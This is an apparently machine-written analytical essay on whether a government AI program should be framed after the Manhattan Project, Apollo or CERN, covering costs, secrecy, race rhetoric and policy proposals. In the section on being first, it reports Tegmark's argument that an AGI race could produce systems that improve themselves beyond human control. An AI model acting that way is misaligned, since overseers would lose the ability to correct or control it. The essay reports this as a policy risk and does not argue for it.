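# Manhattan, Apollo and CERN as names for a national AI program

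## The three original projects and how their names entered AI policy

People who want governments to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often name their proposals after the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program or CERN, three large public research efforts of the twentieth century. The Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Apollo landed American astronauts on the Moon in a public contest with the Soviet Union. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of states that share its costs and publish its results.

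A national AI program is any large AI effort that a government directs or funds, whether or not companies do the work. A government planning to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could call the same program a Manhattan Project, an Apollo program or a CERN for AI. Officials in a rival country and voters at home might draw different conclusions from each name, or they might ignore the name and look at the money.

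### What the three projects were

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two American projects. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), sets out its purpose and rules. CERN's *Our Member States* lists its current members, and its scale of contributions for 2026 shows who pays.

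| | Manhattan Project | Apollo program | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1942–1946 | Fiscal years 1960–1973 | Treaty signed 1953, in force 1954, still running |
| Purpose | Build an atomic bomb | Land Americans on the Moon and bring them back | Basic research on high-energy particles |
| Who ran it | US Army Corps of Engineers | NASA, a civilian agency | A council of member states with one vote each |
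| Who could join | No open admission | A US program without member states | European founders, then other states by unanimous vote |
| What was secret | The project itself, even from most of Congress | Goal, deadline and budget were public | Results are public; members may keep their own security secrets |
| Cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion by NASA's count ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | 1.23 billion Swiss francs from members in 2026 |
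| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | No comparable figure: 25 states pay |
| Length | 5 fiscal years | 14 fiscal years | More than 70 years so far |
| What counted as finished | A bomb that worked, then Japan's surrender | A crew on the Moon and safely home | No end point |

The Manhattan Project grew out of a fear that Germany was building an atomic weapon. The physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up a small committee that achieved little for several years. In January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt gave secret and tentative approval for a bomb, and the Army Corps of Engineers took over. It built a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Nobody knew which fuel would prove practical, so the Army backed two at once, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington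 State. Final approval came in December 1942. The first bomb was tested in July 1945, and the United States bombed two Japanese cities that August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge of the field in 1946, and the project officially ended.

Secrecy shaped the whole effort, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Vannevar Bush, the engineer who advised Roosevelt on wartime science, warned him that defending a funding request before a congressional committee would ruin that secrecy. The first money therefore came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about its purpose. About 125,000 people worked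 on the project at its peak in June 1944. Most did not know what they were making, but Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

Wellerstein also blames secrecy for hiding how the project's cost grew and its purpose changed. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Bush guessed $400 million in December 1942, and the final bill was more than five times his guess. Scientists had begun the work to deter a German bomb, but the government used the weapon on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

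Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in modern dollars vary. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates about $30 billion in 2012 dollars and adds that the figure depends on the price index. The project's share of U.S. war spending is a steadier measure, which he estimates at a little under 1%.

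Apollo had a public goal and deadline. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon, and NASA, which had already studied the idea, could answer quickly, as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts. Congress funded the program that year, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Kennedy promised a landing "before this decade is out", as quoted in CBS News' *Apollo 11*. NASA listed five goals, among them American preeminence in space and scientific exploration, but the landing was the one the public could verify on television. Some 400,000 people worked toward it, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 and the last crew in December 1972. In its budget proposal of 1973, NASA declared that "the planned objectives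 of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money.

NASA puts the total cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion, and the Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The society includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, which probably explains most of the gap. It worked mainly from NASA's public budget submissions, and no outsider could have done the same for the Manhattan Project while it was running. Apollo was less popular at the time than its name is now. Wellerstein points out that many Americans of the 1960s saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda.

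Manhattan and Apollo were each organized around a target, while CERN was set up by a treaty, the Convention that twelve European states signed in 1953. Article II confines CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It also requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to ensure that its experimental and theoretical results are "published or otherwise made generally available". Under Article III, no member state has to pass on information if it considers that doing so would harm its security, so the duty to publish covers CERN's findings but not the work of members' own laboratories.

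The rest of the Convention spreads control. Each member has one vote in the Council, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. Contributions follow national income, so in 2026 Germany pays 20.4% of the members' total, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Article II lists kinds of research and machines but sets no goal that would close the organization once met. CERN is not open to everyone on equal terms. The United States has observer status for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, and China has a co-operation agreement, but neither is a member. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international institute based in Russia.

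The projects also differed greatly in cost. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how states might race to build AGI, Levin and Maas (2020) estimated that this share of GDP would be about $80 billion a year. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider for about $475 million a year over roughly ten years, about 1/170 as much, and several countries shared the cost. Some advocates overstate the American spending. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) write that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of GDP "annually", but the average over the life of either project was lower.

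### How the names reached AI policy

"A new Manhattan Project" was a stock phrase well before AI policy took it up. Wellerstein searched Google's collection of digitized books and found the phrase rare during the Cold War and increasingly common after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people were calling for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or nutritional supplements. The New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2009, would have offered cash prizes for work toward seven aims, from cheaper efficient cars to nuclear fusion. It kept the name and urgency of the original project, which had a single aim, one customer (the government) and no public competition. The House rejected the bill 172 to 256 that June, when its supporters offered it as an amendment.

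The Apollo name entered AI through the company DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, said after Google bought it in 2014 that he and his colleagues had meant to create "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", IBTimes UK reported. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who direct Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, extended the comparison to governments at the end of 2023, when they called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a "moonshot mentality" led by the public sector. Slashdot carried an extract in *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI*.

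The name CERN entered AI policy in late July 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that he envied physicists their international laboratory and wanted a similar AI mission whose results would be a public good. The date comes from New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017), a blog post of 29 July. Proposals for a European or a worldwide CERN for AI came later.

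By 2020, calls for a crash AI effort like the Manhattan Project were "thick on the ground", according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which named a former program director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among those making them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) used the name for work on making AI safe. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

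### Frames, signals and threats

In the study of persuasion, a *frame* is a description that emphasizes some features of a thing and leaves out others. Shoppers think differently about minced beef labeled 80% lean than about the same beef labeled 20% fat. The name "Manhattan Project" has this kind of effect even on people who know the history. Wellerstein observes that most speakers use it to mean a triumph of science, although about 80% of the money went to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge and only 4% to Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers worked. Levin and Maas think the essential similarities between the wartime project and a future AGI effort are massive funding and strategic urgency, and they say nobody would need to gather the scientists at a remote site. Wellerstein thinks the essential feature is secrecy, so two officials could both support "a Manhattan Project for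 AI" and have quite different programs in mind.

A *signal* is an act or statement from which others infer somebody's intentions, whether or not that person means to reveal them. A dinner guest who keeps looking at the clock, for example, signals that he wants to go home. States can send signals to each other through a budget, a new agency or a speech. Observers also use signals to judge what somebody knows. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the conduct of AI laboratories as evidence that AGI was not yet a matter of engineering, since almost none claimed to have a full plan for building it and none had raised even billions of dollars a year.

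Some signals deserve more trust than others. *Cheap talk* is a statement that anyone could make without loss, whatever their intentions. A used-car seller who says the car runs beautifully is offering cheap talk, because the owner of a wreck would say it too. A *costly signal* is an act or statement that would leave someone who did not mean it worse off. If the seller promises to pay for every repair over the next two years, the buyer has more reason to believe the car is sound, because the owner of a wreck could not afford that promise.

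A name alone does not seem to commit a government to anything. A government planning a secret weapon could call its program a CERN as easily as one planning to share everything. A treaty with a clause like CERN's Article II would be harder for the secretive government to sign, because it would then have to publish results it wanted to hide or break its word, though an exemption like the one in Article III would make signing easier. Words can also become harder to abandon once they are spoken. Kennedy's deadline was only a phrase in 1961, but he had stated it in public and with a date, so the whole world would have seen the United States miss it.

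*Threat perception* is a state's judgment of another state's ability and intent to harm it. The Congressional Research Service uses it as one of its criteria for comparing Manhattan and Apollo, and finds that both responded to a perceived threat, the first to a German bomb and the second to Soviet leadership in space. Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the Manhattan Project, although Germany, as Wellerstein notes, looked into atomic weapons but never committed the resources or people that a real bomb program would have needed.

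People who argue over what to call a national AI program disagree about how the name would affect rival governments and people at home. Abroad, they dispute whether the name changes what other governments fear, or whether those governments judge the program only by its money, computers and secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for surviving advanced AI, predicts that a US national project would alarm other nations, which might see it as a Manhattan Project even if Washington did not call it one. Chessen and Martell think the wording matters, and that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavor makes conflict with China less likely. At home, the dispute is whether the name settles in advance how much legislators, engineers and the public expect the government to tell them, when they expect results, and whether they think they are paying for a weapon,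 a national achievement or shared knowledge.

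## The case for a Manhattan Project

The best-known call for an AI Manhattan Project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The first of those ten asks Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

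The commissioners then said Congress should let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and should fund them, "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They also said Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX Rating", the top rank in the system that puts the government's defense orders ahead of a supplier's other customers.

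All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but the vote covered the whole document, including its material on Taiwan and duty-free parcels, so it doesn't show how many of them cared about AGI. The Manhattan Project idea came from Michael Kuiken, who told Axios (2025) about putting it to his fellow commissioners. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in the roughly 800 pages, even though a long section covers competition over AI. It guessed that the recommendation was meant to make the idea respectable and see how people reacted.

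Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a longer case in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. In a passage quoted in The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*, he wrote that AI systems would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade. His chapter "The Project" predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

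Government officials then adopted the name. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). His department also posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports. The department runs laboratories that began as sites of the wartime bomb project, including Oak Ridge, so the Manhattan Project is part of its own history.

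These supporters use the name to urge speed, to make heavy spending and unusual legal powers sound reasonable, and to justify guarding research as a state secret. The name also implies that the first country to finish will settle the outcome. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Urgency

Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this "extremely seriously". The wartime name suits his message because fear of a German bomb drove the original project.

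The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for Helberg's evidence on the day the report came out. He counted 793 pages and 344 endnotes but only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages that recommend racing to build it. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck", but that phrase refers to critical and emerging technologies in general.

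Lovely then looked at the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which calls for China to lead the world by 2030 and sets a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the industry. He compared that target with a commercial forecast of the 2030 market and concluded that the plan described ordinary industrial ambition. The episode reminded him of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

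Lovely also relayed a remark from X that the commissioners' not writing "Apollo Project" was telling. Apollo would have conveyed a contest with a rival just as well, so choosing Manhattan suggests that they were thinking of a weapon, or at least didn't object to the implication.

Kuiken answered that waiting for proof is a mistake. He told Axios that Americans should "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just impressed Washington with its progress. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about the United States being "asleep at the switch" than about too little regulation. Kuiken treated Apollo and the Manhattan Project as one model, since both relied on contracts with industry.

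His answer has some force. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, and a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it. But the assumption that China may always surprise us would justify a crash program whatever China was doing. DeepSeek showed how good Chinese engineers were, not that the government had decided to pursue AGI.

Some of the people spreading the story of a race also gained from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after President Trump's inauguration, saying "America Must Win the AI War". The article says some advocates sincerely believe in the race, while others want contracts or looser rules. Their motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for better evidence than the commissioners gave,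 though it doesn't make the claim false.

Martin and Halina, in their essay on five ways AI differs from the Manhattan Project, count fear of the Nazis among the conditions that made the project work. They doubt that concerns about AI reach that scale. Supporters can reply that the Allies didn't know how weak the German effort was and were acting on a reasonable fear. The decision to continue is harder to defend. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the German threat had largely faded before the project gathered pace. A program that begins in an emergency may have no one responsible for checking whether the emergency is over.

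The historian Adam Tooze thinks the name also reassures people, which works against the urgency. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026) argues that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to pick stories that ended tolerably. They talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, the name encourages Americans to hurry but also to expect that they will win.

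### Money and legal powers

Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* observed that the commissioners gave no budget, but the powers they asked for are large. According to Hyperdimensional, a DX rating could put the government first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, chips already running in American data centers, AI models, data-labeling services and the industrial transformers that new data centers need. The government could not seize private property. Hyperdimensional called these powers close to "command-and-control" over anything officials thought necessary for winning the race, and guessed that the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

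A proposal like that needs a strong justification, and the name "Manhattan Project" offers one that legislators already know. Citing competition with China has a similar effect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Martin and Halina wrote in about 2019 that nobody was spending Manhattan-like sums on any single AI project and that peacetime governments rarely do. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion. They may still be right about governments, but not about spending. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from 2026, counts hundreds of billions of dollars in capital expenditure as part of the American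 AI effort. Hyperdimensional doubted in 2024 that anyone would need data centers costing $100 billion, which also looks mistaken now. Aschenbrenner had expected costs of $100 billion or even $1 trillion, and he saw a government project as a natural way to build on that scale.

But if companies can raise such sums themselves, supporters can no longer base much of their case on money. Tooze sees private finance as the main difference between the two efforts, and blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" for driving the current race. He repeats a colleague's observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over AI development today would inherit investors and lenders who need the work to continue, a pressure the Army did not face in 1942.

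Legal powers are a better argument for the name, because only a state can put itself first in line for chips or relax the rules on contracts. Kuiken said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Hyperdimensional listed what that leaves open:

- who would lead the project, and whether the top AI companies would have to merge;
- who would choose between the companies' different technical approaches;
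- whether the many foreign citizens at these companies could take part;
- whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it.

It also asked how the government could run such a project while bringing antitrust cases against some of the same companies.

Gibbons also worries about who would hold the power. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority. She compares this with the heads of AI companies, who decide more or less alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the nuclear comparison is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. A national program might move the decision from a chief executive to a president. Kuiken would presumably reply as he did when Axios asked him about loss of control. He said he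 would rather the US government had this capability, and would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week".

Martin and Halina's most important objection is that a crash AI program would be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project, which they argue repaid its funding because physicists had already done the basic science. By 1942 physicists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission, and the remaining problems, such as how to detonate plutonium, were mostly engineering. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, in animals or in machines.

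Companies have since built widely used general-purpose AI systems without that theory, relying instead on scaling laws, which are measured regularities rather than explanations. When developers train a larger model on more data with more computing power, its errors in predicting the next piece of text fall by a predictable amount. An engineer can plan a budget around that, much as the Army planned around the physics of fission. But the laws predict only the size of those errors. Hyperdimensional pointed out that each further improvement costs far more than the last, and that fewer prediction errors don't necessarily bring flashes of insight. The objection is weaker than it was in 2019, but it is still uncertain how much a given sum will buy.

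The critics' point about the goal has held up better. After the first test, everyone on the project knew that the bomb worked, whereas researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. The commission's own definition includes both systems "as good as" people and systems that surpass the sharpest minds at everything, and Lovely asked which it meant. Congress could fund a program on those terms for years without being able to tell whether it had succeeded. A contract could set narrower targets, such as a particular score or a working product, but the program would then be a series of purchases, and the comparison with one bomb would be much weaker.

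The wartime project could also recruit many leading physicists who had fled Central Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal. Martin and Halina expect that many advocates of AI would be aghast at sending today's experts to a secret government laboratory. The commission's plan avoids this by paying companies, but it gives up the concentration of talent that made the wartime project so fast.

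Some people use the name without wanting an AGI race. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applies the name to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI-for-science program, and is mostly interested in breaking established experts' hold over research. Neither argument depends on building a secret weapon, and a university researcher could support either one while opposing the commission's plan.

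### Protecting secrets

Aschenbrenner's argument relied heavily on the need for secrecy. He thought American AI companies guarded their work so badly that they were in effect handing it to China, and that they would need the government's help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing it. Both the research ideas behind a model and its weights need protecting. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The Manhattan name makes strict security sound normal because the original project was famously secret.

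Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagree about secrecy. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The leader would then have little time to spare, so he rejects plans that leave AI safety research until just before powerful systems arrive.

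Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, examined Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm even when it works, by preventing organizations from thinking their plans through and by destroying the trust needed for cooperation. Common Dreams similarly complains that secrecy stifled wartime scientists' objections to the military use of atomic energy.

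Security can still be useful. A leak that takes a rival two years to exploit is better for the leader than one that takes two months, and stolen weights would save a rival more work than most stolen ideas. Supporters can fairly point out that the wartime project leaked and still produced the first bomb. But that defends security as a way to gain time, and Aschenbrenner's case depends on gaining enough time to matter.

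Gibbons also points to a difference in who holds the technology. She quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have nothing comparable to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Companies sell AI models to the public, whereas governments keep their bombs, and Gibbons attributes much of the danger to what malicious users do with the models after release. A supporter could treat this as a reason for a state project, which could keep its best system off the market. That would be a much more radical program than the commission's, because the companies the commission wants to hire make their money by selling access to their models.

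### Being first

The commission's word "acquiring" suggests something that a country either has or lacks, like the bomb in 1945. Helberg told Reuters that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover".

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied the day after the commission published. "An AGI race is a suicide race," he writes in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody, he says, knows how to predict or control such a system, or reliably give it goals that match ours. Racing countries would have no time to solve these problems and every incentive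 to hand decisions to the AI. The winner would end up with an AI it couldn't control, possibly running the country's nuclear and financial systems. He calls the contest a "hopium war" because each side is driven by the false hope that AGI will give it power. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that strengthen industry, science and defense without being general minds.

Kuiken's preference for American over Chinese control doesn't answer this argument, since Tegmark claims that neither government would be in control. Aschenbrenner has a better reply. He argues that a fast, well-guarded American project would be safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety, while one with a close rival could not. His argument depends on the size of the lead. The Cipher Brief's article puts the American advantage in frontier models at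 two to three months, down from more than a year, despite export controls on chips. If that is right, the United States has very little time to use for safety, and a more public race could shrink the lead further by persuading China to try harder.

The United States wouldn't necessarily win a state-run race either. Hyperdimensional quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt-scale data center in about six months and pool its chips there, though it hadn't yet tried. A government-directed contest would favor China, which has more practice at directing industry. Some opponents of the race add that a rival that feared an American monopoly might sabotage the project.

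The Cipher Brief's article also rejects the idea that AI has a finish line, describing it as a continuously developing technology "with no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". It argues that the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI through its economy first. Tegmark also argues against racing, but he thinks there is a threshold, beyond which a system improves itself out of human control. Getting there first matters enormously and may be fatal if the threshold exists, but brings only a few months of sales if it doesn't. The case for a Manhattan Project requires both that the threshold exists and that people remain in control after crossing it, and the commission's report argues for neither.

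Martin and Halina find one real likeness between the two efforts in what happens after success. People remember the Manhattan Project as a success because it produced a working bomb. Its scientists foresaw some of what followed, and a group of them at Chicago urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb as a weapon. The government used it anyway, and an arms race followed. Martin and Halina expect governments to treat the products of AI research the same way. Supporters of the commission's plan may see nothing wrong with elected officials overruling scientists, but AI researchers who hope to influence how their work is used would have to accept the risk of being overruled.

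### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

Most of this debate is about whether AI resembles the bomb closely enough. Hatz thinks critics make too much of the differences. Scholars usually justify the comparison by pointing to similarities, she reports, but several of the uses they make of it don't need the two technologies to be closely alike. She found that researchers use nuclear history in three main ways:

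- **As a vocabulary.** Nuclear strategists developed precise ideas about deterrence and stability, and AI researchers borrow them to describe competition between states, including where it differs from the Cold War.
- **As a source of warnings.** The failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, suggests that rivals will reject arrangements that lock in one country's lead.
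- **As a license for ambitious ideas.** Serious people once proposed giving atomic energy to an international monopoly, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic controls on AI.

The commission used the name mainly in the last of these ways. If Hyperdimensional was right about the trial balloon, the commissioners wanted to make a drastic policy acceptable to discuss, and they succeeded. Hatz's examples of this use are proposals for international control, but the commission proposed a national race. The same history supports both, so citing it doesn't settle which is wiser. Hatz also found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, although they accept it for some military uses.

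Her selection of works probably favors the comparison. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendations for AI, so the people most likely to dismiss it were less likely to be counted. She does report the main criticisms, including that software is hard to monitor and that private companies, not governments, lead its development. Martin and Halina go further and would compare AI to the electrical grid instead of the bomb. The grid spread piecemeal from private companies, provoked arguments about who should control it and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They admit that the grid is a duller comparison, and it seems an unlikely name for a government program.

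## The case for an Apollo program

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell made the main argument for the Apollo name in April 2025, in reply to the commission's call for a Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former American diplomat who works at RAND, a policy research institute, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Like the commissioners, they want the United States to lead in AGI. They point out that both historical projects took about the same share of the economy in a peak year, which would be $100 billion today. So they object to the Manhattan model's secrecy, military control and single purpose, rather than its size.

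Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, so they think a project built around one use would miss most of its value. Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced guidance and propulsion technology that both civilians and the military used. They also follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how well it spreads inventions through its economy.

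### Secrecy and public trust

Chessen and Martell believe that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are greater. They expect a loss of public trust to bring heavy regulation and slow adoption, and their example is nuclear power. They count only 11 deaths from it in the United States over 70 years, yet the public turned against the industry because people associated reactors with nuclear weapons and feared the invisible effects of radiation. They think a secret, military AGI program would make people suspicious of AI in the same way and would concentrate power in a few hands, which they consider a danger to democracy.

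The example only partly supports their conclusion. People could have feared radiation, and accidents like the one at Chernobyl, even if nobody had ever built a bomb. The association with weapons came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it depended on what the project made rather than on its name. An AGI program named after Apollo could earn the same reputation by building weapons. Their argument against secrecy is stronger without the example, because voters can't weigh the risks of a program they aren't allowed to see.

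Chessen and Martell's program would still need some secrets. They expect that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, and they want the government to help protect such models from theft. They also think attempts to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail. These positions are compatible if the government publishes its budgets, goals and test results while companies keep their model weights secret, but the program would then be less open than "whole-of-society" suggests.

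### Why China might win a construction race

If AI keeps improving with computing power, the country that builds the most data centers and power stations has an advantage, and Chessen and Martell think that country could be China. China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and it is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls make advanced chips harder for China to get, but it can use older chips in larger numbers and more efficiently. Chessen and Martell conclude that the United States should compete on inventing AI and putting it to use, where an open society has an advantage.

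American companies have so far spent much more on AI than Chinese ones. Al Bayan's news report *من سبوتنيك إلى ديب سيك* ("From Sputnik to DeepSeek") cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The United States also had 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. The investment figures exclude government money, but the Chinese state fund that the Alexander Hamilton Society describes comes to only about $7 billion a year ($138 billion over twenty years).

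Despite all that spending, the best American model was only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Al Bayan. Chessen and Martell may have overestimated how soon China would outbuild the United States, but they seem right that construction alone won't decide the contest. An Apollo program would still be part of the construction race, since one of its seven aims is to expand the electricity supply.

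### What the program would do

Chessen and Martell want the program to:

- spread AI through the economy, with public education, shared tools for particular industries, and local offices that help small businesses as agricultural extension offices help farmers;
- develop specific uses, such as personalized teaching, health care, more responsive government and cyber defense;
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect, partly in case China succeeds with one of them;
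- test models for safety and protect them from theft and manipulation;
- collect national data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems and data from machines that act in the physical world;
- expand energy production, particularly from nuclear fission;
- conduct careful diplomacy with China to avoid a dangerous escalation.

Nothing on the list requires the government to train a leading AI model itself. That makes sense because companies already do, but it is quite unlike Apollo. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, even though private firms did much of the work. No one has that role in the development of AGI. NASA could also show the public its plans because the program belonged to the government. AI companies have competitors,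 so they would keep much of their work private whatever Washington called the program.

The list looks more like the government-funded energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service compared that research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo and found two important differences. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including commercial success and protecting the environment, while Apollo had one. Energy research also had to produce results that private buyers wanted, while the government was Apollo's only customer. Between 1975 and 1980 the energy programs cost about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, but most people consider them less successful.

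Chessen and Martell's aims could conflict too. Thorough safety testing may delay the spread of AI, and protecting models from theft may keep researchers from studying them. A general-purpose technology probably needs a program with many aims, but legislators who vote for "an Apollo program" may expect one spectacular result and lose patience with one that mostly helps small businesses use software.

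### Apollo was also a race

Chessen and Martell hope that a peaceful frame will help avoid a militarized race with China. But President Kennedy started Apollo to win a race. At a White House meeting in November 1962, he said the Soviet Union had "made this a test of the system", according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. He told NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." Apollo even had the DX rating that the commission wants for AI. Kennedy did propose a joint Moon flight to the Soviets, so he didn't see rivalry as the only option.

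American politicians still use the space race as a story about winning. The introduction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it "just like we won the space race". Under the heading "Organize to Win", SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, from another Washington policy group, recommends parallel "moonshot" programs dedicated to acquiring AGI, which is close to the commission's plan but in the language of Apollo.

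Chessen and Martell mix the same appeals. They want a peaceful framing, but they also want "AI dominance" and list "U.S. space dominance" among Apollo's achievements. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from their article that the Americans meant to win. Chessen and Martell offer no evidence that the peaceful wording would outweigh that impression.

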